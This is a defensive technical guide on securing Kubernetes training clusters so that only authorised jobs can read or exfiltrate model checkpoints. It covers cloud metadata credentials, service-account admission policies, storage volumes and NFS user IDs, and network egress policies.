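A pod may get cloud credentials even if its account has no cloud role. Cloud machines can get credentials for their own role from a metadata service at 169.254.169.254. Nodes need that role to join the cluster and pull images. If pods can reach the service, they can use the role too, and AWS notes that this includes pods that already have a role through IRSA or Pod Identity. If an administrator has let the node's role read the model bucket, for example to fill a node's checkpoint cache, every pod on the node may be able to read the bucket, whatever its `serviceAccountName`. The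 node's role should therefore have no access to checkpoints.

On AWS, an administrator can close the route with two settings on each node. One requires version 2 of the metadata service, which makes programs fetch a session token first. The other sets the hop limit to 1, so the reply containing the token can't travel beyond the node's own network into a pod's. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* stresses that requiring version 2 is not enough without the hop limit. The hop limit alone doesn't help much either, because version 1 doesn't require a token. The AWS guide mentions node templates that set the limit to 2, so running nodes are worth checking. Turning off the metadata service can break node software that depends on it.

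The hop limit doesn't affect pods with `hostNetwork: true`. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* advises forbidding host networking for untrusted pods, and the baseline level forbids it. Training jobs that need host networking for RDMA belong on nodes whose role has very few permissions.

The same guidance also suggests closing the route with a network policy that blocks 169.254.0.0/16. That range includes 169.254.170.23, the address of the Pod Identity agent, so the policy can cut pods off from their own roles. Blocking only 169.254.169.254 avoids the problem on AWS, but on GKE pods need that address to get their own identity.

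Ordinary pods on GKE reach GKE's metadata server instead of the machine's, but pods on the host network still reach the machine's for most uses. The feature is also set separately for each node pool, a group of similar nodes. Google Cloud says that turning it on for a cluster leaves existing pools unchanged, and an administrator can turn it off for one pool. Pods in a pool without it can use the node's identity, and a submitter can choose such a pool through `nodeSelector`. Administrators should turn the feature on in every pool that training jobs can reach, or refuse selectors that lead to pools without it.

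### Kubeflow's shared accounts

Kubeflow, a set of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes, gives each user or team a profile with its own namespace. Kubeflow's controller creates two service accounts there, `default-editor` and `default-viewer`. Notebooks run as `default-editor`, and so do pipeline steps in multi-user installations unless the submitter names another account. In the standard installation, `default-editor` can create pods and read Secrets in the namespace. Kubeflow's optional plugins for AWS and Google Cloud also attach the profile's cloud identity to `default-editor`.

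A notebook therefore has both the API access to start other pods and the cloud role to read the profile's checkpoints. A rule that forbids only the account named `default` doesn't prevent this. An administrator can leave out the cloud plugin, create a separate account for training and link the storage role to that account. `default-editor` then keeps the API access that notebooks use. Because that access includes creating pods, a notebook can still start one under the training account unless an admission rule prevents it.

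### Admission rules for accounts and tokens

The first policy compares each pod's account with a list in an annotation on the namespace, so each team can have its own list:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: training-identity
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
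      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - message: "This namespace does not allow that service account."
    expression: >-
      object.spec.serviceAccountName in
      namespaceObject.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})
      [?'example.com/job-accounts'].orValue('').split(',')
  - message: "Set automountServiceAccountToken to false."
    expression: >-
      object.spec.?automountServiceAccountToken.orValue(true) == false
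  - message: "Pods may request tokens only for the cloud provider."
    expression: >-
      object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v,
      v.?projected.?sources.orValue([]).all(s,
      !has(s.serviceAccountToken)
      || s.serviceAccountToken.?audience.orValue('') in
      ['sts.amazonaws.com', 'pods.eks.amazonaws.com']))
```

For `team-a`, the annotation would be `example.com/job-accounts: finetune`. Leaving `default` off the list forbids it, and a namespace without the annotation accepts no pods. The last check allows the tokens that the AWS webhooks add, because Kubernetes runs validating policies after webhooks that change pods. Turning off the automatic mount doesn't affect those tokens.

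This policy can't tell Alice from a colleague, because the Job controller requests the pods for both. If `team-a` keeps `evaluator` for two people, a second policy has to check the Job itself:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: job-account-permission
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["batch"]
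      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["jobs"]
  validations:
  - message: "You may not run jobs under this service account."
    expression: >-
      authorizer.group('').resource('serviceaccounts')
      .namespace(request.namespace)
      .name(object.spec.template.spec.?serviceAccountName.orValue('default'))
      .check('use').allowed()
```

The expression checks with the cluster's authorization system whether the submitter has a permission called `use` on the named account. Kubernetes doesn't define this permission, but RBAC accepts any word as an action, so an administrator can grant `use` on `finetune` to the whole team and on `evaluator` to two people. The check works only if submitters can't create pods directly or through other types, such as Deployments. It fails for Jobs that a CronJob or an operator creates, since the requester is then a controller.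 For those Jobs, the rule has to check the object the person submitted.

Clusters that run jobs through queues can also tie accounts to queues. Kueue, a queueing system for Kubernetes, reads the queue's name from a label on the Job. The submitter sets both the label and the account, so a rule has to check that the two match.

A third rule should check ServiceAccount objects when they are created or updated, and refuse the cloud annotations `eks.amazonaws.com/role-arn`, `iam.gke.io/gcp-service-account` and `azure.workload.identity/client-id` from anyone except administrators and the controllers that set them. On a cluster that links accounts to storage, it is simpler to remove submitters' permission to create or edit service accounts. They rarely need it, although Kubernetes intends users to be able to create service accounts for specific tasks.

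### What authorization and cloud policy have to decide

None of these policies covers a person who gets a token without submitting a job. Kubernetes' built-in `edit` role, a common choice for team members, lets its holder request tokens for service accounts in the namespace and act as those accounts. Someone with this role could get a token for `evaluator` with AWS as its audience and use it from a laptop. Permission to create and read Secrets has a similar effect, because Kubernetes still lets users create a Secret containing a token that never expires for an account they choose. Submitters therefore need a narrower role that lets them create Jobs and read logs but not request tokens, impersonate accounts, or create or read Secrets.

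Refusing role annotations also has limits, because a program with an IRSA token can send it to AWS with the name of any role, regardless of the annotation. Which roles it gets depends on their trust policies. To let a whole namespace use a role, AWS's instructions replace the account's name in the trust policy with `*`. If the namespace is `team-a`, every account in it can then read whatever the role can read, and the list of permitted accounts no longer protects that storage. The trust policy of any role that can read weights should name one exact account. With Pod Identity, conditions in the trust policy can limit which accounts, namespaces and clusters may use the role.

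On Google Cloud, a rule in one cluster doesn't protect a bucket from another cluster, because accounts with the same name and namespace share one identity across all clusters in a project. Another team with its own cluster in the project can create a `team-a` namespace with a `finetune` account and read Alice's checkpoint. *About fleet Workload Identity Federation* describes the same behavior for a fleet, a group of clusters that can span projects. Putting the clusters in separate projects prevents this for single-project identities, and a condition in the bucket's policy can also name the permitted cluster.

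An attacker who controls a node also gets its pods' tokens. Since Kubernetes 1.33, however, the API server has let a kubelet request tokens only for audiences that pods on its node already use, unless an administrator allows more. An attacker who steals a kubelet credential from a node without cloud-linked pods therefore can't use it to get AWS tokens. Sites that keep weights in the cloud can benefit from this by running jobs with storage roles on separate nodes from notebooks and other work that runs untrusted code.

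## Secrets, volumes and storage drivers that expose checkpoints

Training jobs often read checkpoints as files on a mounted volume, in which case the job's cloud role usually doesn't affect access. The files a job can open depend on settings that Alice can edit: the claims, Secrets and storage drivers named in its pod template and, on a shared file system, the user and group IDs it runs with.

### Secrets that a pod names

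Kubernetes limits a Secret to 1 MiB, so it can't hold model weights, but it can hold a storage key or a registry password. A pod template can name a Secret in several places:

| Field | Who receives the contents |
|---|---|
| `volumes[].secret`, or a `secret` source in a `projected` volume | Containers that mount the volume, as files |
| `env[].valueFrom.secretKeyRef`, `envFrom[].secretRef` | That container, as environment variables |
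| `imagePullSecrets` | The kubelet, to fetch private images |
| `volumes[].csi.nodePublishSecretRef` | The storage driver on the node |

The kubelet fetches these Secrets with the node's permissions, and Kubernetes doesn't check whether the submitter is allowed to read them. If an administrator denies Alice permission to read Secrets in `team-a`, she can still submit a job there that loads a storage key from a Secret and prints it to the log. Permission to create pods therefore in effect includes permission to read the namespace's Secrets, and Kubernetes' *Secrets* warns that permission to create a Deployment does too.

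Kubernetes 1.32 deprecated `kubernetes.io/enforce-mountable-secrets`, an annotation for limiting pods to the Secrets listed on their service account. Kubernetes now advises using separate namespaces instead. It also suggests audit rules that alert when one user reads many Secrets at once. Such a rule catches direct reads through the API, but when a pod uses a Secret, the audit log records a read by the node.

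Giving a Secret to only one container can protect it from malicious code in the pod's other containers. For example, a second container in Alice's pods could hold the key for uploading finished checkpoints, so that a malicious library in the training container wouldn't find it. This doesn't restrict Alice, because she writes the template for both containers.

Some teams package models as container images, so a pull Secret can give access to weights even though containers don't receive the Secret. A pod that names the right pull Secret can run such an image and read the files in it. A node that has already pulled the image may also start it for a pod without the Secret. The built-in `AlwaysPullImages` admission controller prevents this by making the kubelet check with the registry each time it starts a container.

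### Claims and the volumes behind them

A persistent volume is an object that describes a piece of storage, such as a network disk or an NFS directory. A persistent volume claim binds to exactly one volume, and a pod can use only claims in its own namespace.

Each volume binds to only one claim, but several volumes can point to the same data. For example, an administrator can give twenty teams the same file system by creating twenty volumes with the same server and path, one for each namespace. All twenty claims then lead to the same directories.

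Users in any namespace may be able to claim a volume that isn't yet bound. According to Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes*, a claim can name the volume it wants in `volumeName`, and the control plane then checks only the storage class, access modes and size. Someone in another namespace could therefore claim a volume that an administrator prepared for `team-a`. Setting `claimRef` in the volume reserves it for one claim.

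A new claim's `dataSource` field can also name an existing claim or a snapshot, and a driver that supports copying then fills the new volume with the same files. A rule that forbids the name `base-checkpoint` would miss a copy called `scratch`. Pods can create claims too, through `ephemeral` volumes, which contain a claim template with the same fields. The restricted level accepts `ephemeral` volumes, so a list of permitted claim names protects little unless the rule also covers these templates.

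Kubernetes uses access modes mainly to match claims with volumes, so a volume marked `ReadOnlyMany` may still be writable once a pod mounts it. `ReadWriteOnce` limits a volume to one node, where several pods can share it. Only `ReadWriteOncePod` limits it to a single pod, and it works only with CSI drivers, the programs that attach external storage to nodes and pods. None of the modes determines which user's pod gets the volume.

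The `readOnly` flag prevents a job from writing to a volume but not from copying weights out of it. Under `persistentVolumeClaim` it applies to every container in the pod, while on a volume mount it applies to one container. Blocking writes also helps protect other checkpoints, because write access to one can lead to read access to others. Many PyTorch checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. If Alice's job could change a checkpoint that another team loads, code hidden in the file could run with that team's mounts and identity. PyTorch has blocked this by default since version 2.6, but a script can turn the protection off.

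At the baseline level, Pod Security Admission rejects a pod that mounts a node's directory directly through `hostPath`. But if a persistent volume points to the same directory, the pod specification contains only the name of a claim and passes even the restricted level. Permission to create persistent volumes therefore amounts to access to the nodes' disks, and Kubernetes advises reserving it for trusted operators and the components that create volumes automatically.

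### Inline volumes

A pod can also describe its storage directly, without a claim. The baseline level allows this for NFS, and restricted refuses it. But restricted accepts volumes of type `csi`, which may lead to the same place:

```yaml
volumes:
- name: direct                  # refused by restricted
  nfs: {server: nfs.internal, path: /models}
- name: through-driver          # accepted by restricted
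  csi:
    driver: nfs.csi.k8s.io
    volumeAttributes: {server: nfs.internal, share: /models}
```

Administrators normally set a driver's attributes in a storage class, but inline use lets anyone who can create a pod set them instead (Kubernetes, 2022). *KEP-596*, the Kubernetes design proposal for inline CSI volumes, uses the NFS driver as its example. If an administrator installs that driver with inline use enabled, anyone who can create a pod can mount any NFS volume. The proposal leaves it to driver vendors and each cluster's own admission rules to prevent this.

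The simplest remedy is to turn off inline use by removing `Ephemeral` from `volumeLifecycleModes` in the driver's `CSIDriver` object. The kubelet allows inline use only if that entry is present, and a driver that lists no modes supports only persistent volume claims. Once the entry is removed, jobs that use the driver inline will fail to start.

Kaplan's team found that the Pod Security Standards let pods mount such volumes by default. Administrators had to either judge a driver safe for everyone or install a separate admission tool. In *Use cases for potential KEP*, Kaplan (2021) proposed an option between these two to the Kubernetes developers.

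OpenShift now has a built-in control. An administrator gives each `CSIDriver` object the label `security.openshift.io/csi-ephemeral-volume-profile` with one of the three Pod Security levels as its value. According to OKD, a pod may use the driver inline only if its namespace enforces that level or a more permissive one:

| Level of the namespace | Driver labelled restricted | Driver labelled baseline | Driver labelled privileged |
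|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Baseline | Allowed | Allowed | Denied |
| Privileged | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Red Hat's *Default behavior for the CSI Volume Admission plugin* explains that OpenShift treats a driver without a label as privileged and a namespace without a label as restricted. The Azure File driver comes labelled privileged, so ordinary training namespaces can't use it inline. The plugin checks volumes only when someone creates a pod, and it doesn't check those that pods use through claims. The label applies to the whole driver, so once a namespace may use an NFS driver, the label doesn't limit which server or directory its pods request.

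### Whose credential opens the storage

CSI drivers get their storage credentials in several ways, and the method determines which field an administrator has to control.

| Source of the credential | What decides which weights open |
|---|---|
| A Secret that the pod names | The rights of that Secret, which must be in the pod's namespace |
| A Secret that the persistent volume names | The claim |
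| The driver's own account | The claim or the inline attributes, within the driver's rights |
| The pod's service account, whose token the driver receives | The account's cloud role |

A storage driver is riskiest when it uses its own account to reach storage. If that account can read every model bucket, the driver will mount any of them for a pod with the right claim or attributes, even if the pod's own account has no access. The driver also runs on every node that needs the storage, so an attacker who controls one node may get the driver's credentials. Red Hat's *Using Container Storage Interface (CSI)* advises giving the driver on the node as few storage credentials as possible. The Hugging Face intrusion, which a later section covers, involved a CSI driver with excessive permissions.

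When the driver uses the pod's service account, the storage provider can apply the account's own limits, and the rules on `serviceAccountName` also protect the volume. However, the driver must handle the account's token carefully. Kubernetes used to pass it among ordinary volume settings, and two drivers wrote tokens to their logs (CVE-2023-2878 and CVE-2024-3744). Drivers can now opt in to receiving the token in a field meant for secrets, an option that became stable in Kubernetes 1.36.

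### Two specifications that differ in one number

NFS commonly relies on ordinary file permissions, as does Lustre, a file system that many large clusters use for training data. In the usual NFS setup, the node sends the process's numeric user and group IDs with each request, and the server compares them with the file's owner, group and mode. The server accepts these IDs without verifying them, and the node gets them from the pod specification.

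Suppose an administrator has given `team-a` a claim called `shared-models` for the whole of this tree:

```text
owner  group  mode        directory
20017  20017  drwx------  /models/team-a/base-70b
20031  20031  drwx------  /models/team-b/reward-70b
```

Here are two alternative specifications for the same pod:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata: {name: reader, namespace: team-a}
spec:
  securityContext:
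    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 20017            # opens team-a/base-70b
    seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
  containers:
  - name: trainer
    image: registry.example/pytorch-train@sha256:...
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: models, mountPath: /models}
  volumes:
  - name: models
    persistentVolumeClaim: {claimName: shared-models, readOnly: true}
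---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata: {name: reader, namespace: team-a}
spec:
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 20031            # opens team-b/reward-70b
    seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
  containers:
  - name: trainer
    image: registry.example/pytorch-train@sha256:...
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
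    volumeMounts:
    - {name: models, mountPath: /models}
  volumes:
  - name: models
    persistentVolumeClaim: {claimName: shared-models, readOnly: true}
```

Of the two models, the first pod can read only the base model and the second only the reward model. Both pods run the same signed image and pass the restricted level, which allows any user ID except 0.

If the directories were open to their groups (mode `drwxr-x---`), Alice would need only a group number to get in. She could put 20031 in `runAsGroup`, `supplementalGroups` or `fsGroup`. On shared file systems, Kubernetes usually doesn't change the files' ownership to match `fsGroup`, but it still adds that group to the pod's processes.

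The image can also add groups, unless the pod sets `supplementalGroupsPolicy: Strict`. According to Kubernetes (2025), that setting became stable in version 1.35 and needs at least containerd 2.0 or CRI-O 1.31. The pod's status lists the user and groups that each container's first process started with, so administrators can find containers that already receive extra groups.

Some file servers ignore the groups that a node sends and look up the user's groups from the user ID. NFS servers can do this, and Lustre servers often do. `supplementalGroups` has no effect on these servers, but a submitter who enters a colleague's user ID also gets the access of that colleague's groups.

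A rule on these fields controls only the identity a process starts with, and a process that is or becomes root can usually switch to another user. The ID rules therefore also need the restricted level's settings, which prohibit privilege escalation and capabilities that change IDs.

### Admission rules for storage

This policy takes its permitted values from annotations on the namespace and covers debugging containers, which can set their own user ID and load Secrets into environment variables:

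```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: training-storage
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
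  variables:
  - name: ns
    expression: "namespaceObject.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})"
  - name: id
    expression: "int(variables.ns[?'example.com/job-id'].orValue('-1'))"
  - name: vols
    expression: "object.spec.?volumes.orValue([])"
  - name: ctrs
    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers
      + object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])
      + object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([])
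  validations:
  - message: "This volume type or storage driver is not allowed."
    expression: >-
      variables.vols.all(v, has(v.persistentVolumeClaim)
      || has(v.emptyDir) || has(v.configMap)
      || has(v.downwardAPI) || has(v.projected)
      || v.?csi.?driver.orValue('') in ['approved.csi.example.com'])
  - message: "This claim is not allowed, or must be read-only."
    expression: >-
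      variables.vols.all(v, !has(v.persistentVolumeClaim)
      || v.persistentVolumeClaim.claimName in
      variables.ns[?'example.com/write-claims'].orValue('').split(',')
      || (v.persistentVolumeClaim.?readOnly.orValue(false)
      && v.persistentVolumeClaim.claimName in
      variables.ns[?'example.com/read-claims'].orValue('').split(',')))
  - message: "Training pods may not load Secrets."
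    expression: >-
      variables.vols.all(v, v.?projected.?sources.orValue([])
      .all(s, !has(s.secret)))
      && variables.ctrs.all(c,
      c.?env.orValue([]).all(e, !has(e.valueFrom)
      || !has(e.valueFrom.secretKeyRef))
      && c.?envFrom.orValue([]).all(e, !has(e.secretRef)))
  - message: "Use this namespace's user and group ID."
    expression: >-
      object.spec.?securityContext.?runAsUser.orValue(0) == variables.id
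      && object.spec.?securityContext.?runAsGroup.orValue(0) == variables.id
      && variables.ctrs.all(c,
      c.?securityContext.?runAsUser.orValue(variables.id) == variables.id
      && c.?securityContext.?runAsGroup.orValue(variables.id) == variables.id)
  - message: "Other groups are not allowed."
    expression: >-
      object.spec.?securityContext.?fsGroup.orValue(variables.id)
      == variables.id
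      && object.spec.?securityContext.?supplementalGroups.orValue([])
      .all(g, g == variables.id)
      && object.spec.?securityContext.?supplementalGroupsPolicy
      .orValue('Merge') == 'Strict'
```

For the fine-tuning job, the namespace `team-a` needs three annotations:

```yaml
example.com/job-id: "20017"
example.com/read-claims: base-checkpoint
example.com/write-claims: finetune-output
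```

Alice's job passes with the security settings from the section on privileges. It mounts the base checkpoint read-only, writes only to `finetune-output` and runs as user 20017. If she changes the user ID to 20031, names a different claim or removes `readOnly` from the base checkpoint, the API server rejects her pods. It also rejects all training pods in a namespace without the annotations.

Some clusters will need exceptions. Tools may give a job's pods SSH keys through a Secret, which the policy would reject unless an administrator permits that Secret by name. For an approved inline driver, another rule must check `volumeAttributes`, which determine what the driver mounts.

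The policy treats everyone in `team-a` alike. If only two people should have access to some checkpoints there, the simplest solution is a separate namespace with its own ID and claims. Alternatively, a rule on the Job can check whether the submitter has permission to use a given ID, like the check on service accounts.

Two more rules cover objects that a pod only refers to. The first requires `has(object.spec.claimRef) && !has(object.spec.hostPath)` on persistent volumes, so that each volume belongs to a named claim and none uses a `hostPath` directory. Volumes that CSI drivers create for new claims normally have a `claimRef` already, but tools that offer empty local disks for any claim need an exemption. `local` volumes also need a check on their paths. The second rule refuses claims from ordinary submitters that set `dataSource` or `dataSourceRef`. Without it, a submitter could delete `finetune-output`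 once no pod is using it, then create a claim with the same name that contains a copy of another model.

### What only the storage server can enforce

All these rules depend on the nodes sending correct user IDs. An attacker who controls a node can send any ID, and with ordinary NFS security the server can't detect this. A program inside a pod may not need a mount if it can connect to the NFS server over the network, because it can then make requests itself with any user ID. Administrators should therefore block pods from connecting to the storage servers. This doesn't break NFS mounts, because the node makes those connections.

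The server can limit which machines may mount each directory, export base checkpoints read-only, and replace the IDs that clients send. The common "root squash" setting replaces only user ID 0, which restricted also forbids, so it wouldn't stop the second specification above. Exporting `/models/team-a` only to that team's nodes and mapping every user to 20017 would stop it, because 20031 would no longer have any effect. Lustre has a similar feature called nodemaps, which can also confine a group of machines to one directory.

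These measures control access by machine, so they can't separate two teams whose jobs share a node. To separate them, the server has to authenticate each user, which NFS supports through Kerberos, a system that issues users cryptographic tickets. The site then has to deliver a ticket to each job's pod and renew it for as long as the training run lasts.

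## Network membership and egress limits for jobs that hold weights

A job that can read a checkpoint may also be able to send it to another machine. Kubernetes limits connections with network policies, which select pods by label, and the person submitting a job writes its labels. Unless an admission rule checks those labels, Alice can choose her job's network access, just as she could choose its user ID.

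### How network policies combine

By default, a pod may open any connection. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that once a policy in the pod's namespace selects it for egress (outgoing traffic), the pod may open only the connections that such policies allow. Ingress (incoming traffic) works the same way.

These policies can only allow connections, and their permissions add up. If one policy lets a pod reach only the DNS server and another lets it reach everything, the pod can reach everything.

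A connection between two pods needs permission on both sides, but replies pass automatically. Egress rules alone therefore don't keep weights in a pod, because another pod can connect to it and receive the weights as the reply. A namespace that holds weights should restrict both directions:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: default-deny, namespace: team-a}
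spec:
  podSelector: {}                # every pod in the namespace
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: weights-peers, namespace: team-a}
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {example.com/egress: weights}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {example.com/egress: weights}
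  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {example.com/egress: weights}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
```

`default-deny` blocks all traffic, including DNS lookups. `weights-peers` then lets the four pods of Alice's job find and reach one another. The pods don't need network access to a file server because the node mounts the checkpoint for them.

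Adding a hyphen before the second `podSelector` in the DNS rule would allow traffic to every pod in `kube-system` and to any pod in `team-a` with the DNS label.

The API server accepts NetworkPolicy objects even if the cluster's network plugin ignores them. Flannel, for example, doesn't enforce them and was the default plugin in Virtuozzo's clusters up to Kubernetes 1.29, according to Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*. An administrator should therefore start a pod with the `weights` label and check that it can't reach an outside address. The plugin also needs time to process a new policy, and a pod that starts before it finishes may run unprotected. The API doesn't show when the plugin has finished, so `default-deny` should exist before anyone submits a job to the namespace.

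### Tying the label to the account and volumes

Alice's label belongs in the pod template, because the plugin matches the labels of pods and not those of the Job. She could write `general` there instead of `weights`, or change the label while the pod runs. The following policy works out the correct value from the pod's service account and volumes:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
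kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: training-network
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  variables:
  - name: ns
    expression: "namespaceObject.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})"
  - name: label
    expression: >-
      object.metadata.?labels.orValue({})
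      [?'example.com/egress'].orValue('')
  - name: general
    expression: >-
      object.spec.serviceAccountName in
      variables.ns[?'example.com/public-accounts'].orValue('').split(',')
      && object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v,
      has(v.emptyDir) || has(v.configMap)
      || has(v.downwardAPI) || has(v.projected)
      || (has(v.persistentVolumeClaim)
      && v.persistentVolumeClaim.claimName in
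      variables.ns[?'example.com/public-claims'].orValue('').split(',')))
  validations:
  - message: "The egress label does not match the job's account and volumes."
    expression: >-
      request.operation == 'UPDATE'
      || variables.label == (variables.general ? 'general' : 'weights')
  - message: "The egress label cannot change."
    expression: >-
      request.operation == 'CREATE' || variables.label ==
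      oldObject.metadata.?labels.orValue({})
      [?'example.com/egress'].orValue('')
  - message: "Host networking is not allowed."
    expression: >-
      request.operation == 'UPDATE'
      || !object.spec.?hostNetwork.orValue(false)
  - message: "This network annotation is not allowed."
    expression: >-
      object.metadata.?annotations.orValue({}).all(k,
      !(k in ['v1.multus-cni.io/default-network',
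      'config.cilium.io/disable-source-ip-verification']))
```

The namespace's annotations list the harmless accounts and claims. For example, `team-a` might set `example.com/public-accounts: notebook` and `example.com/public-claims: training-data`. A pod may use the `general` label only if it runs under a listed account and mounts only listed claims, apart from scratch space and configuration. Every other pod must use `weights`, so a claim that nobody has classified is treated as if it held weights. Alice's job uses the `finetune` account and mounts `base-checkpoint`, so the API server rejects it unless it has the `weights` label.

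When someone edits an existing pod, the policy checks only that the label stays the same and that the pod has neither of the two annotations in the last rule, so controllers can still update most pods that are older than the policy. Writes to the `pods/status` subresource can also change labels, and submitters have no reason to make them.

A job that holds weights must not be able to write to a claim that `general` pods can read, or it could leave a copy of the weights there for one of those pods to send out. The storage policy makes every claim outside `write-claims` read-only, so no claim should appear on both that list and `public-claims`. Notebooks that need a writable claim of their own belong in a separate namespace.

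The last rule rejects two annotations. The first lets a pod on a cluster with Multus replace its default network, which may also replace the plugin that enforces the policies. The second turns off a check in Cilium, a widely used network plugin that normally lets a pod send packets only from its own address. *Cilium 1.20* (Vibert and Chaiehloudj, 2026) describes this new option, which applies to single pods in namespaces where an administrator has allowed it. The device policy already restricts the separate annotation for second networks to an approved value.

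### Requiring default-deny egress

The label is useless in a namespace without network policies. An admission policy can't search the cluster for them, but it can load one object by name as a parameter:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: require-default-deny
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  paramKind: {apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1, kind: NetworkPolicy}
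  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - message: "default-deny must select every pod and allow nothing."
    expression: >-
      params.spec.?podSelector.?matchLabels.orValue({}).size() == 0
      && params.spec.?podSelector.?matchExpressions.orValue([]).size() == 0
      && ['Ingress', 'Egress'].all(t,
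      t in params.spec.?policyTypes.orValue([]))
      && params.spec.?ingress.orValue([]).size() == 0
      && params.spec.?egress.orValue([]).size() == 0
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: require-default-deny
spec:
  policyName: require-default-deny
  validationActions: [Deny]
  paramRef:
    name: default-deny           # looked up in the pod's own namespace
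    selector: null
    parameterNotFoundAction: Deny
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels: {example.com/training: "true"}
```

If `default-deny` is missing or someone has added an exception to it, the API server rejects new pods in any namespace with the training label.

Network policies are additive, so a second policy that allows all egress would cancel the protection. Kubernetes' built-in `edit` role lets its holder create network policies, so submitters shouldn't have it in these namespaces. Styra's *Kubernetes Policy Library Rules*, a set of ready-made admission rules, includes one rule that limits who may change network policies and another that keeps their egress rules within approved address ranges. Other rules in the set reject pods or pod templates not covered by any network policy. Requiring coverage alone is weaker than default-deny, because a policy can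 cover a pod and still allow all its traffic.

### Cluster-wide policies

An administrator can use a ClusterNetworkPolicy, a newer policy type that covers the whole cluster and can deny traffic, to avoid depending on each namespace's policies. Each of its rules accepts a connection, denies it or passes it on. According to Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies*, the network plugin checks policies in the Admin tier first, then ordinary network policies, then the Baseline tier, which holds defaults that a namespace can override. Within the Admin and Baseline tiers, the first matching rule wins, and policies with lower priority numbers come first. If no rule matches, the plugin allows the traffic.

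The example below keeps pods with the `weights` label inside the cluster, whatever their namespace's policies allow:

```yaml
apiVersion: policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha2
kind: ClusterNetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: weights-stay-inside}
spec:
  tier: Admin
  priority: 10
  subject:
    pods:
      namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {example.com/training: "true"}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {example.com/egress: weights}
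  egress:
  - name: inside-cluster
    action: Pass
    to:
    - namespaces: {}
  - name: everything-else
    action: Deny
    to:
    - networks: ["0.0.0.0/0", "::/0"]
```

The `Pass` rule leaves traffic between pods to the namespace's own policies. The `Deny` rule needs address ranges because a rule that selects namespaces matches only traffic inside the cluster. Google's sample for isolating a sensitive namespace denies traffic to all namespaces, but on its own it does not block traffic to the internet. A job that downloads its checkpoint from object storage needs `Accept` rules before the `Deny` rule for the storage service and the source of its credentials.

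The type is still in alpha. The Network Policy API's *API update for v1alpha2* (2025) merged two earlier types, AdminNetworkPolicy and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy, into it. Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, listed Calico and Kube-OVN among the plugins that supported it in June and expected a beta around November's KubeCon conference. Cilium added support in July. Mitchell (2026), in *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*, reported in August that Google offered it as a preview. The Network Policy API project warns in *Versioning* that types below beta may change incompatibly or disappear, so clusters that adopt it now should keep `default-deny` too.

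### Rules by domain name

Ordinary network policies can name address ranges but not domains, which is inconvenient because the addresses of outside services change. The alpha ClusterNetworkPolicy has a field for domain names, and some platforms have their own types:

| Type | Can deny explicitly | Domain names | API version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetworkPolicy | No | No | `v1` |
| ClusterNetworkPolicy | Yes | Yes, for egress | `v1alpha2` |
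| CiliumNetworkPolicy | Yes | Yes | `v2` |
| FQDNNetworkPolicy, on GKE | No | Yes | `v1alpha1` |

Microsoft sells domain filtering on its managed Kubernetes service as a paid add-on.

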